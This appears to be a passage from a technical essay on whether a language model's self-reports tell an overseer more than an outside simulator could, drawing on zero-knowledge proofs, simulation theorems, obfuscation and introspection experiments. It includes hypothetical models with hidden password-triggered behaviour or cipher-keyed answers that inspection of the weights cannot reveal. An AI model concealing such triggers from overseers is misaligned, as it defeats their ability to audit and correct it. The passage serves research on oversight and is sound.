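Drawing fresh questions after fixing S rules out a table of answers, but S could still contain a full copy of the model's weights. Complexity theory calls information that a program receives in advance for a particular case advice. If outsiders may be tailored to M without limit, restricting A to the text achieves nothing. One remedy is to limit the length of S. Another is to choose S before M, so that the same outsider has to work for many models. A third is to count only outsiders that somebody could build with the permitted access. This last option seems closest to what an overseer needs, but it makes the definition depend on what people know how to do.

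If S may be tailored by training, we must decide whether the training counts towards t. Bernstein and Lange show how much this kind of choice can matter in cryptography. They give strong evidence that there are attacks on the cipher AES-128 that run in considerably fewer than the 2¹²⁸ steps usually thought necessary. The attacks pose no danger, because finding them would take far more work than the usual attack. But the standard definitions count only the work of running an attack, so by those definitions the cipher is weaker than people thought. They recommend changing the definitions so that an attack counts only if someone can construct it.

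For self-reports, the answer depends partly on how often the overseer will use the outsider. Suppose training the predictor in the invented case takes as much compute as 100,000 runs of the model. If the overseer asks 1,000 questions, training adds the compute of 100 runs to each answer, so running a copy would take much less compute if the weights were available. If the overseer asks ten million questions, training adds only one hundredth of a run to each. How large t should be is a separate problem.

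The training a model needs before it can report on itself also matters. Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples before testing its self-predictions, and they gave the outside model the same number and mix of examples. This comparison is fair when a model needs special training to report on itself, but sometimes it doesn't. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that prolonged training on a decision task could lead models to report their learned preferences accurately, even with no self-reports in the training examples. If a model acquires this ability as a by-product of training it needed anyway, the overseer doesn't have to train it further to get the reports, but would still have to train an outside predictor.

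### Establishing the target fact

Measuring any surplus requires knowing F(M, x) from a source other than R. If researchers used the model's later explanation to confirm its earlier one, a consistent story would look like accurate self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues avoided this by giving the model the original prompt in a separate conversation and recording its answer. Because the conversation was separate, the model also couldn't read its own prediction and act to match it.

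When the target fact is how often a model does something, researchers have to estimate it from repeated runs, so even a perfect prediction will disagree somewhat with the measurement. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the best score a perfect predictor could achieve given this noise, and left out cases where the behaviour was too noisy or too constant to rank. They also found that training a model on records of its own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the trained model's reports partly described the model as it was before training. Researchers therefore have to measure F again after any such training.

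For internal states, researchers can set the right answer themselves by altering the activations. Ferrara also included runs with no alteration, so that a model that always reported a change would score no better than guessing, rather than being right every time. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses "introspection" only for reports about internal states and prefers terms such as "self-modeling" for predictions of behaviour. F(M, x) can stand for either, if there is an independent way to check it.

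### Where the comparison with zero knowledge breaks down

A prover in cryptography usually has a secret that the verifier lacks, such as the relabelling in the graph protocol. A language model may have no secrets, since some developers publish the weights. The comparison is closest when the weights are private. A developer could build a model that answers "yes" or "no" to each request by applying a strong cipher with a secret key stored in its weights. The model can predict its own answers perfectly. An outsider who can only send it other requests can't predict them with more than 50% accuracy without breaking the cipher, so the surplus is 50 points. If the weights are made public, anyone can read the key and the surplus disappears.

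The other difference is that cryptographers can show a protocol is zero-knowledge by describing a simulator and proving that it works, whereas showing that a model's report adds something would require proving that no outsider within the budget can match it, including outsiders nobody has thought of. Complexity theorists call such a result a lower bound, and they can rarely prove one for problems of practical interest. The secret-key example avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the cipher is strong.

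Cryptographers face the same problem with ciphers. Bernstein and Lange explain that they usually conjecture that the best known attack on a well-studied cipher is close to the best possible one. They then prove that anyone who can break a larger system can also break the cipher, so they do not have to study every system separately. Rogaway argues for stating such results in terms of what people know how to do. For example, anyone who knows how to break a system built on a hash function also knows how to find a collision in that function. Claims about self-reports could rest on a similar conjecture if many people tried and failed to build better outside simulators. But developers replace their models frequently, so researchers would not have the years that cryptanalysts have had to attack the same few ciphers. There is also no known reason why predicting an ordinary language model should be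 as hard as breaking a cipher.

An experiment can therefore show only that the outsiders tried so far have failed. A single better outsider can overturn the result, as happened with a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. They gave models statements that contradicted what the models had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured from the activations how strongly the models represented each belief. The models then had to predict which of three groups the measurement fell into. Their success seemed to show that they could monitor their own beliefs. On one version of the task, Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48%.

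Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the same task, using only the numerical codes that a model assigns to two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any further processing. It was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma, so the models' success did not require access to their own activations. But the classifier learned from up to 450 examples, while the models had only 30 in their prompts. Someone who counts training data among the outsider's resources could reasonably ask for the comparison to be repeated with equal numbers of examples.

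## Can short answers always be imitated?

Every function with a yes-or-no output, however hard to compute, has a simulator whose answers look right to every distinguisher somewhat smaller than the simulator (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, 2009). So no model can pass a look-alike test with yes-or-no self-reports if the outsider's budget is large enough compared with the distinguisher's size and the distinguisher is not given the target fact.

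To state the theorem, let g(x) be the probability that the model answers "yes" to a question about the input x, and let h(x) be the probability that the simulator does. The size of a program is the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it. The distinguisher receives a random x and one answer, which comes from either the model or the simulator. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, give the result in this form:

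for every g, every size s and every margin ε, there is a simulator h of size O(s/ε²) such that no distinguisher of size up to s has an advantage above ε

The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor. At ε = 0.1, the simulator is about 100 times as large as the distinguishers, times that constant. The theorem places no condition on g, so the bound is the same whether a model does a trillion steps of arithmetic for each answer or takes its answers from a fixed table of random bits.

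### How the simulator improves

Trevisan and colleagues give two proofs. The one with the better bound uses every successful distinguisher to correct the simulator. For a given distinguisher, let f(x) be its chance of outputting 1 when the answer is "yes", minus its chance of outputting 1 when the answer is "no". Its advantage is then

| E[ f(x) · (g(x) − h(x)) ] |

where E stands for the average over x. The construction goes roughly like this:

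1. Start with h(x) = 0 for every x, so that the simulator always answers "no".
2. Look for a distinguisher of size up to s with an advantage above ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, replace h with h + εf, or with h − εf if the average has a minus sign. Cut off any values below 0 or above 1, and return to step 2.

Suppose that a model, when asked whether it would refuse a request, answers "yes" for 30% of all requests and for 90% of those about weapons, which make up a fifth of the total. With ε = 0.1, a distinguisher that outputs 1 whenever the answer is "yes" has an advantage of 30 points over the first simulator. Two corrections raise h to 0.2 everywhere, which reduces this advantage to 10 points, no longer above the margin. Another distinguisher outputs 1 only for "yes" answers to requests about weapons. Its advantage is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 14 points, so the next correction raises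 h to 0.3 for those requests only. The corrections continue until no distinguisher of the permitted size has an advantage above ε.

They must stop fairly soon. Consider the average squared error, E[(g(x) − h(x))²], which is at most 1 at the start and can never fall below 0. A correction changes it by

−2ε · E[f · (g − h)] + ε² · E[f²]

The distinguisher's advantage was above ε, so the first term reduces the error by more than 2ε². The second term adds at most ε², because f lies between −1 and 1. Limiting h to values between 0 and 1 only brings it closer to g. Every correction therefore reduces the error by at least ε², and there can be at most 1/ε² corrections. The finished simulator runs the distinguishers used in those corrections, at most 100 if ε = 0.1, and combines their results, so its size is about s/ε².

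### Longer answers

Many self-reports contain more than one bit. Cryptographers have studied longer answers because encryption devices can leak a few bits about their secret keys. If an attacker could have simulated the leaked bits, the leak does little harm. Jetchev and Pietrzak (2014), in *How to fake auxiliary input*, extended the theorem to answers of ℓ bits, with a simulator about 2^(3ℓ)/ε² times as large as the distinguishers. Skorski (2015), in *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited*, found two errors in their proof and corrected the factor to 2^(4ℓ)/ε⁴. Skorski also proved a bound with the factor 2^(5ℓ)/ε², which is smaller when ε is very small and the answer is short.

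Vadhan and Zheng had obtained a simulator of size s·2ˡ/ε² + 2ˡ/ε⁴, where the second term does not depend on the size of the distinguishers. Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, reduced the simulator's size to 2ˡ/ε² times that of the distinguishers, ignoring logarithmic terms. The table gives the simulator's size at ε = 0.1, without constants or logarithmic terms.

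| Bound | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 20 | ℓ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetchev and Pietrzak, corrected | 160,000 s | 10²⁸ s | 10¹²⁰⁸ s |
| Vadhan and Zheng | 200 s + 20,000 | 10⁸ s + 10¹⁰ | 10³⁰³ s + 10³⁰⁵ |
| Skorski | 3,200 s | 10³² s | 10¹⁵⁰⁷ s |
| Chen and colleagues | 200 s | 10⁸ s | 10³⁰³ s |

For yes-or-no answers, the guarantee is strong. For a 20-bit answer, which is one of about a million possibilities, even the best bound allows the simulator to be 100 million times as large as the distinguishers. At a thousand bits, which is 125 characters of ordinary text or a sentence of about 20 words, the guarantee has no practical value, because nobody could build a simulator as large as it allows. Length here means the number of bits needed to pick one report from all the possible ones. If a model always chooses between the same two paragraphs, and the simulator has both, the choice is a single bit.

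No proof can remove the factor 2ˡ if some widely trusted ciphers are as strong as they seem. Jetchev and Pietrzak give the cipher AES as an example. Suppose each input contains a block of text and its encryption under a new 128-bit key, and the answer is the first ℓ bits of the key. A distinguisher can check these bits by trying all 2¹²⁸⁻ˡ ways to complete the key. If a simulator's bits pass this check, the simulator and the distinguisher have together found the key. If finding a key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the simulator must have done nearly all of them, about 2ˡ times as many as the distinguisher. Chen and colleagues also proved a lower bound that nearly matches their simulator, but it covers only simulators that run the distinguishers without looking inside them and meet one further mild condition.

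### Larger distinguishers

Trevisan and colleagues show that an overseer can sometimes make the look-alike test work by using distinguishers larger than the simulator. For every size s, they find a function that no circuit of size s gets right more than 55% of the time, but that a somewhat larger circuit computes perfectly. A distinguisher that contains the larger circuit can check each answer, so it detects every simulator of size s.

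In that example, the function depends on the limit on the simulator's size. Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, which supersedes their paper of the year before, show what happens if the function is fixed first and the size limit may depend on it. There is then always some size at which a simulator fools distinguishers far larger than itself. They call it a supersimulator. For every function g of n bits with a one-bit output, every power k and every ε, there is a size s with

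n ≤ s ≤ n^(k^O(1/ε²))

and a simulator of size at most s that fools every distinguisher of size up to sᵏ to within ε.

One of the two proofs uses the same kind of corrections as before, but lets the distinguishers grow with the simulator. A simulator of size s is tested against distinguishers of size sᵏ. When one of them succeeds, the correction increases the simulator's size to about sᵏ, and the next distinguishers may have size (sᵏ)ᵏ. The average squared error still falls with each correction, so the growth has to stop after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The simulator then fools all the distinguishers allowed at its current size.

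For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala give n^(10³⁰⁰) as the upper limit for s. A complete table of the function's answers has 2ⁿ entries, which is fewer than n^(10³⁰⁰) unless the input is longer than about 10³⁰³ bits. For any input that could exist, the theorem therefore allows a simulator larger than a list of every answer the model could give. The theorem still matters in principle because it shows that making the distinguishers polynomially larger does not always fix the look-alike test, at least when ε stays fixed.

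### A coin flip that passes

A simulator can pass every permitted distinguisher even if it has no information about the model. One model in the previous section takes its answers from a cipher with a secret key, so outsiders can only guess them. A simulator that tosses a coin for each request will pass the look-alike test for this model.

The reason is a classic theorem by Andrew Yao. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) states a version that covers short answers. For a one-bit answer, some efficient algorithm can predict it noticeably better than by guessing if and only if some efficient distinguisher can tell the true answers from coin flips.

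Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 on 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. A coin flip is correct half the time, so the distinguisher outputs 1 on 50% of coin flips, and its advantage is 10 points. Anyone could turn it into a predictor by tossing a coin, giving it the result as a proposed answer, and switching to the opposite answer if it outputs 0. The predictor would be right 60% of the time. So if nobody can predict the answer better than by guessing, no such distinguisher exists.

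An overseer who relied on the look-alike test would conclude that the reports from the model with the key add nothing, even though they raise accuracy by 50 points.

The same problem is milder when outsiders can partly predict the answer. Suppose the more likely answer to each request is right with probability 75%, and no efficient program can recognise the exceptions. A simulator that always gave the more likely answer would be right 75% of the time, but a distinguisher could detect it because it never gave the other one. To avoid detection, the simulator has to give the less likely answer a quarter of the time, which makes it right in only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases.

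Trevisan and colleagues prove that the simulator's error rate is at most about twice that of the best predictor no larger than the distinguishers, plus a small term that depends on ε. In the example, the simulator's error rate is 37.5% and the best predictor's is 25%. The theorem therefore gives an overseer a guarantee of accuracy, but only relative to what outsiders of that size could achieve anyway, so the guarantee is worthless if the best of them is wrong half the time.

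### Showing the distinguisher the target fact

Showing the target fact F(M, x) to the distinguisher but not to the simulator fixes this problem. For the model with the key, a very small distinguisher can then check each answer against the target fact and get an advantage of 50 points, so the coin-flipping simulator fails. If outsiders may also succeed by being more accurate than the model, this is the accuracy version of the test.

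The theorem does not apply to this version because its correction step no longer works. Each correction builds a successful distinguisher into the simulator, but here that distinguisher needs F(M, x), which the simulator doesn't have. If the simulator also received F(M, x), the theorem would apply again, but the imitation would be trivial, because the simulator could copy the fact and occasionally give a wrong answer to match the model's mistakes. If neither received it, the coin would pass the test. The test therefore has to give F(M, x) to the distinguisher but not to the simulator.

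An outsider can still pass the accuracy test by finding an efficient way to compute the target fact. Whether such a method exists depends on the model and the question, and no general theorem settles it.

A result about zero-knowledge proofs shows that a test means little if the distinguisher lacks the relevant facts. Chung, Lui and Pass studied a weak form of zero knowledge in which the statements come at random from a distribution and the simulator may depend on that distribution and on the size of the distinguishers. The distinguisher sees the statement and the verifier's own input, but not the prover's private input. Jetchev and Pietrzak give a short proof that every interactive proof with short enough prover messages has this property, including proofs in which the prover reveals a bit that the verifier could not have computed.

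The standard definition of zero knowledge avoids this problem by requiring one efficient simulator to fool efficient distinguishers of every polynomial size, including those larger than itself. The simulator must do this for each statement separately, whereas the weak form only requires it on average. A distinguisher for one statement can have the correct answer built in, which has the same effect as showing it the target fact. Because the simulator has to work for all statements, it can't have every answer built in.

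### Where the surplus is

The theorem can also help to explain a surplus in accuracy. Trevisan and colleagues use it to prove Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. Suppose that every outsider of a certain size is wrong on at least a fraction δ of the questions. The lemma guarantees that there is a selection of questions, making up at least a fraction δ of the total, on which every somewhat smaller outsider is right at most slightly more than half the time. (Strictly, it is a way of weighting the questions in which none counts for more than 1/δ times its usual share.)

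If a model is always right about itself and the best outsider is right 90% of the time, the average surplus is 10 points. The lemma implies that there is a set containing a tenth of the questions on which somewhat smaller outsiders do little better than guessing, so the model's surplus over them there is close to 50 points. An overseer would gain most by asking the model those questions, but the lemma gives no way to recognise them, and they need not share a topic or anything else a person would notice.

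### Predictors judged by their outcomes

In 2021, Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Yona applied the same idea to programs that assign probabilities to individual events, such as a 70% chance that a certain patient will recover. Nobody can check that figure directly, because the patient either recovers or doesn't. They proposed to judge a predictor by drawing artificial outcomes from its probabilities and asking whether a distinguisher can tell them from real ones. They called this standard outcome indistinguishability. It has four levels, which *Supersimulators* describes by what the distinguisher may see:

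- With no access, it sees only the case and an outcome. The simulators from the theorem are exactly the predictors that pass at this level.
- With sample access, it also sees the predicted probability for that case.
- With oracle access, it may ask for a limited number of the predictor's other predictions.
- With code access, it receives the predictor's whole program.

Sample access is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, a condition researchers developed to make predictions fairer. Roughly, about 70% of patients given a 70% chance of recovery must recover, and this must also hold within many overlapping groups, such as women or people over 60. Hu and Vadhan extend a form of sample access to answers of several bits. With code access, the distinguisher must be larger than the predictor to read its program. Dwork and Tankala point out that the 2021 construction for code access already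 implied that supersimulators exist, although nobody had explored what that meant for complexity theory.

If nobody can predict an event better than by guessing, a forecast of 50% is the best available, so it isn't a flaw that a predictor can pass with a coin flip. By contrast, a model that answers "yes, I would refuse" makes a definite claim that the overseer can compare with what the model does. Outcome indistinguishability would suit self-reports better if the model stated a probability, such as a 70% chance of refusing, but the overseer should still compare the forecasts with the outcomes to see whether the model predicts itself better than an outsider does.

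### How far the theorem applies

The guarantee holds on average over the inputs, so a simulator can fail completely on a rare topic. Suppose 5% of requests are about poisons, and the model always answers that it would refuse them while the simulator always answers that it would not. This difference adds at most 5 percentage points to any distinguisher's advantage, which is within the margin at ε = 0.1. An overseer could catch this failure by setting ε at 0.04, but the simulator that the theorem guarantees would then be 625 times as large as the distinguishers, up to the constant, instead of 100 times. The overseer could instead test requests about poisons separately.

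The theorem also guarantees that a simulator exists without giving a practical way to build one. Step 2 of the construction requires finding a successful distinguisher among all circuits of size up to s, or establishing that there is none, and nobody can search them all for any realistic s. In practice, researchers would train a distinguisher on examples of the model's answers. If the training failed, they would not know whether the simulator was good or the training was poor. If a test counts only outsiders that somebody could build, a model could pass the look-alike version even though a successful imitator exists.

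Ordinary machine learning may get close to such simulators without following the construction. Dwork and Tankala cite a result that the neural network with the smallest squared error for its size automatically satisfies multicalibration, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. However, training does not always find that network.

The theorem adds little for distinguishers large enough to run the model. Suppose one run of the model takes C steps and a distinguisher may use C/100. At ε = 0.1, the simulator for a one-bit answer then takes about C steps, even ignoring the constant. A copy of the model takes the same number of steps and imitates the model perfectly. For 20-bit answers, the copy takes fewer steps than the theorem's simulator once the distinguisher may use more than about one hundred-millionth of a run.

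## What if the outsider can read and run the weights?

An outsider who has a model's weights can run a copy, ask it the same question and get the same report. If the model needs C steps of computation to produce the report, so does the copy. This is the most serious objection to the definition, because it applies to every question, however well the model knows itself:

for every budget t ≥ C, the model's surplus over the best outsider with the weights is at most zero

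The outsider doesn't need the seed. Without it, the copy may answer a particular question differently, but its answers come from the same distribution, so they are right just as often. The objection also applies to reports about internal states, since the outsider can recompute the activations from the weights and the text. In an experiment such as Lindsey's, where a researcher adds a pattern to the activations, the only difference is that the outsider also needs the pattern.

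Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, makes the same point about self-simulation, where a model answers a question about its behaviour by internally computing that behaviour and reporting the result. A second model could simulate the first in the same way and describe its behaviour equally well.

A defender of the definition could limit the outsider to fewer than C steps, withhold the weights, or forbid the outsider from asking the copy about itself.

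### Less computation than one run

An outsider with a budget below C cannot finish running the copy, so it needs a shortcut. The closest thing to a theorem ruling out shortcuts is the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that programs with enough extra time can solve problems that no program can solve without it. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) describes how Seth Lloyd applied the theorem's proof method to predicting decisions.

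Suppose a predictor could give the yes-or-no answer of any program that finishes within N steps, and always took clearly fewer than N steps itself. Someone could then write a contrary program that receives another program's code, uses the predictor to find out what that program would answer if it received its own code, and gives the opposite answer. The contrary program does little more than run the predictor, so it finishes within N steps. But when it receives its own code, it gives the opposite of the predictor's answer, so the predictor is wrong about it. Any method that works for all programs must therefore sometimes take longer than the program whose answer it predicts.

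This rules out a general shortcut, but it doesn't show that any given model lacks one. The contrary program is built only to defeat one predictor. A model that refuses every request may use a trillion steps each time, yet an outsider can predict it perfectly without any computation. In Lloyd's summary, one can predict some deciders all the time and all deciders some of the time, but not all deciders all the time. One wrong answer is also enough for the argument, while the accuracy test averages over many questions.

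Lloyd's argument also limits self-prediction, because a decider cannot in general know its own decision without a process at least as involved as making it. Suppose a model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it approves or rejects a loan, but can give a prediction of its decision in 50 tokens. That prediction can be reliable only if there is a shortcut to the decision. An outsider with the weights can use the same shortcut by asking a copy of the model for the 50-token prediction. C is then the computation needed for the prediction, which is much less than the computation needed to run the copy through the full decision.

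### What the outsider may see

An outsider without the weights can't run a copy of the model, so the model keeps its surplus over customers and many outside auditors, but not over the developer, who is often the overseer. Relying on this restriction also makes self-knowledge resemble secrecy, because if a thief copied the weights, the model's surplus over the thief would fall to zero even though the model hadn't changed.

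A model has the most room for self-knowledge when the outsider can read only the text of the conversation, but it may still show none. Song and colleagues asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. They did no better than guessing, and no better than other models that saw only the request and the sentence. Temperature isn't used in the forward pass, so it affects later activations only through the tokens picked, which the outsider can also read. A model could in principle compare those tokens with the scores it gave them, but these models apparently didn't.

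An outsider who can query the model can collect examples of its behaviour and learn from them. The rules must then exclude the request x as well as the question q, since the outsider could otherwise submit x and watch what the model does. Even with both exclusions, the model may have no advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answers. Each learned from data about itself and, in a separate run, from data about the other. In both cases, the outside model did as well as the model predicting itself. The model would keep more of its advantage if its behaviour were hard to learn from examples, as with the cipher and secret key.

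What an outsider can learn from activations depends on which run they come from. If the model is answering q, the last layer's activations determine the scores of the possible answers, so the outsider practically has the report already. If the model is responding to x as an ordinary request, the outsider must first learn what the activations mean. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what features of the activations encode, how the activations affect one another and the output, and which input tokens influenced an answer. They report that models had an advantage in explaining themselves on all three tasks, especially when there was little training data.

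Li expects such advantages because a model already uses its own activations to process language, while an outside explainer has to learn how to translate them. The advantage is that the model needs less training, and it depends on how much data the outsider gets. Whether this advantage counts as self-knowledge depends on whether the outsider's training is included in the outsider's budget.

### Holding code without understanding it

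An outsider with the weights has everything that determines the model's output, but may still understand very little about the model. Cryptography depends on this difference. Someone with the code for a one-way function can easily compute the output for any input, but can't feasibly find an input that gives a particular output. Code is also often hard to understand without any cryptography. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) says that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs".

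The paper asks whether programmers could make code unintelligible on purpose. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites another program P as O(P), which must give the same outputs as P without being much larger or slower. Ideally, O(P) would be a virtual black box, which Barak and colleagues define with a simulation test:

for every efficient reader B there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every program P, | Pr[B(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1] | is negligible

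S^P means S can send inputs to P and see the outputs, but never sees any code. If such an obfuscator existed for all programs, a developer could publish an obfuscated model, and an efficient reader would learn nothing from it beyond what queries would reveal.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof starts with two programs that contain the same pair of secret random strings, α and β, each k bits long. The first, a lock, outputs β if its input is α and k zeros otherwise. The second, a tester, takes a program's code as input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 only if the result is β.

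Someone who has the code of both programs can give the lock to the tester and see a 1, however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled them. Someone who can only send queries can't tell the lock from a program that always outputs zeros unless they guess α, and each guess has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being right. The code therefore reveals something that efficient queries do not. The paper then combines the two programs into one. It also constructs programs whose original source code anyone can recover from any equivalent program, although queries alone would not reveal even one chosen bit of it.

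These programs are contrived, and nothing suggests that a language model's weights can be read so easily. But the result shows that having a program's code can be more useful than only being able to run it. Barak and colleagues also considered a small-scale version of Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide from a program's code any non-trivial property of what the program computes. In the small-scale version, if an efficient algorithm can decide such a property from a circuit's description, then querying the circuit would have been enough. They could not settle whether this is true, but if one-way functions exist, it is false when the algorithm only has to be right about certain circuits.

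The paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that when two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient reader can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) gives the example of a banking program that contains the user's password. If some equivalent program keeps the password hidden, obfuscating the original hides it too, since a reader who found the password could tell the two obfuscated versions apart.

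Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, describe indistinguishability obfuscation as the best possible obfuscation, because it hides anything that some obfuscator can hide. They also proved that if it exists, many cryptographic functions can't be virtual black boxes to a reader with suitable side information. For example, the side information can be a puzzle that only someone with a short program for the function can solve. A reader with an obfuscated copy has such a program, but nobody can construct one efficiently just by querying the function.

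Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build this kind of obfuscation from four well-studied assumptions. Their security proof uses the simulator for short answers that Chen and colleagues had found two years earlier. According to Quanta Magazine, the method was far from practical in 2020. It would also be insecure against powerful quantum computers, since quantum attacks break one of the four assumptions, and no replacement from well-founded assumptions is known, according to Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026) in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, report that the existing candidates based on lattices, a common source of quantum-resistant cryptography, all need new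 assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

Obfuscation doesn't answer the copying objection, because an outsider can still run a copy of an obfuscated program. It could help only against outsiders with budgets below C. In the cipher example, an outsider who reads the key in the weights can compute the cipher directly, which takes far fewer steps than running the whole model. If obfuscation hid the key, the outsider might have to run the whole model.

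### A password the model cannot report

A model can have hidden behaviour that no efficient reader of its weights would detect. But the model doesn't necessarily know a fact just because outsiders would find it hard to discover.

Suppose that a model's weights contain the hash of a long random password, and an input containing the password unlocks some unusual behaviour. The model checks each input by hashing the relevant part and comparing the result with the stored hash. An overseer asks the model which input unlocks the behaviour. The person who chose the password may know, but an outsider who finds only the hash in the weights can't answer, because the hash function is one-way. The model can't answer either. It can check a password it is given, but has no better way than the outsider to work backwards from the hash. If it could state the password within C steps, an outsider could get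 the password by running a copy for C steps, so the function would not be one-way.

An extractor could recover the secret key from the model that contains it, whereas in the password example it could recover only the hash.

The same reasoning holds for any target fact. If no outsider with the weights and a budget of C can output the fact, the model can't output it either, because a copy of the model is one of those outsiders. A proof that a fact is this hard to extract from the weights would therefore also prove that the model lacks this self-knowledge.

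### Forbidding questions to the copy

The definition already forbids the outsider from asking the model q. Extending this rule to copies would prevent even an outsider with the weights and a large budget from getting the report by copying the model. But it is difficult to distinguish asking the copy from other uses of the weights.

An outsider could reword q, or ask the copy what "an assistant like this one" would do. A broader rule might forbid every question about the model. But the outsider could still give the copy the request x, stop the forward pass at the first layer where the activations show whether the model will refuse, and use a small classifier to read the answer from them. If the model's self-report depends on the same activations, the outsider has run the part of the network that forms the report, without asking the question.

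The outsider could also compute the activations for the words of q once, store them, and load them before each new request. Later tokens depend on earlier ones only through their activations, so the copy would respond as if it had read the question, without being given the words again.

It is also unclear what counts as a copy. Researchers train models called explainers to describe another model's inner workings, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they typically start from a copy of that model. Training changes the weights, but there is no obvious point at which the explainer stops being the original model and becomes an outsider. An outsider could also reorder the neurons within each layer and adjust the connections to match, which would change the list of weights without changing what the model computes.

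Obfuscation would make a ban on copies even harder to enforce. Suppose one outsider runs a copy of the model and another gets exactly the same answers by a different method. If their programs are the same size, after padding if necessary, indistinguishability obfuscation would prevent any efficient inspector from telling which one is the copy. The simulation test avoids such problems because it depends only on the outsider's answers, access and budget, whereas a ban on copies requires judging how the outsider reaches those answers.

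### Does a perfect predictor contain the model?

Krumm and Müller tried to make such a judgement precise while studying a different question, whether people can have free will if physical laws determine what they do. They imagine a cook called John who decides each morning what to make for breakfast. Sometimes he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan his apartment and brain, then simulate both on a computer locked in a safe. The simulation correctly predicts the omelette, but it may finish before or after breakfast.

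Krumm and Müller argue that the timing should not affect whether John chose freely. They ask instead whether the computer had to reproduce his thoughts about his wife to get the right answer. They call a process the computational source of its outputs if reproducing them typically requires an almost exact step-by-step simulation of the process, however long that takes.

If language models were sources in this sense, the copying objection would be weaker. An outsider who had to simulate the model step by step would have no independent way to arrive at the report, and the copy's answer would be the model's own answer repeated. But an overseer who ran the copy would still learn nothing more by asking the original, so this is a reason to credit the model with knowledge rather than to count its report as extra evidence.

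Krumm and Müller conjecture that computational sourcehood is typical of programs. To state this exactly, they need a test for whether one machine contains a simulation of another. They consider universal machines, which can run any program, and require a simple function φ that reads the program's state from the machine's state:

state of the program after step n = φ(state of the machine at time τ(n))

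Here τ(n) is a time by which the machine has simulated step n. Textbook universal machines pass this test for every program, but others do not. For example, if a program computes an enormous prime, ignores it, and outputs nothing, a universal machine could recognise the program and stop immediately. Krumm and Müller therefore require step-by-step simulation only for a large and varied set of programs.

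The word "simple" is a bigger problem. Suppose φ may be any function whose running time is proportional to the size of the state it reads. Then a machine that only counts its own steps qualifies as a simulation of every program, because φ can read the count, run the program itself for that many steps, and output the resulting state.

A stricter meaning of "simple" has the opposite fault of excluding some machines that do carry out the simulation. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that runs each program step by step but encrypts the program's working memory. At each step, it decrypts the one memory cell it needs, updates it and encrypts it again. It encrypts the bit in cell n by combining it with another bit, aₙ, which takes an enormous number of steps to compute. Suitable bits exist because, by the time hierarchy theorem, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about 2²ⁿ steps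 but not in about 2ⁿ. The machine carries out the same simulation as an ordinary one and gives the same outputs, but no simple function can read the program's state from it.

The argument is informal, and Krumm and Müller state its assumptions. As a possible repair, they suggest that φ should preserve structure, so that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the machine. They have no rigorous definition of "similar" and haven't settled the conjecture. An outsider could run an encrypted copy of a model in the same way, so this work doesn't yet provide a workable rule against copies.

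Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle the case of a particular model. Computational sourcehood concerns the structure of a prediction and the time hierarchy theorem concerns its speed, but both are about programs in general. The conjecture is also about predictors that reproduce every output exactly, whereas in the accuracy test an outsider needs to get only the target fact right, and only as often as the model does. Krumm and Müller point out that Kepler's laws give a good approximation of a gas planet's orbit without describing its molecules. Whether a model will refuse a request may similarly depend on a few features of the request, even if nobody could predict the model's exact words without running it.

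## How large a compute budget should the outsider get?

An outsider who has a model's weights and enough compute to produce one report can always match the model by running a copy. Outsiders with less access also tend to do better with more compute, so whether a model passes the accuracy test can depend on the budget t.

Cryptographers usually allow an attacker any polynomial running time instead of choosing a number. This works because a cipher comes in many key lengths. If an attack becomes a thousand times faster, users switch to a longer key, which slows the attacker far more than it slows them. A trained model has no equivalent of a longer key, so factors that the theory ignores become decisive. For example, a simulator that takes t² steps to imitate a t-step computation still runs in polynomial time. But a model with 70 billion weights uses about 10¹² steps to write seven tokens, and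 the square of that is 10²⁴, which is comparable to the number of steps used to train some large models.

### Precise zero knowledge

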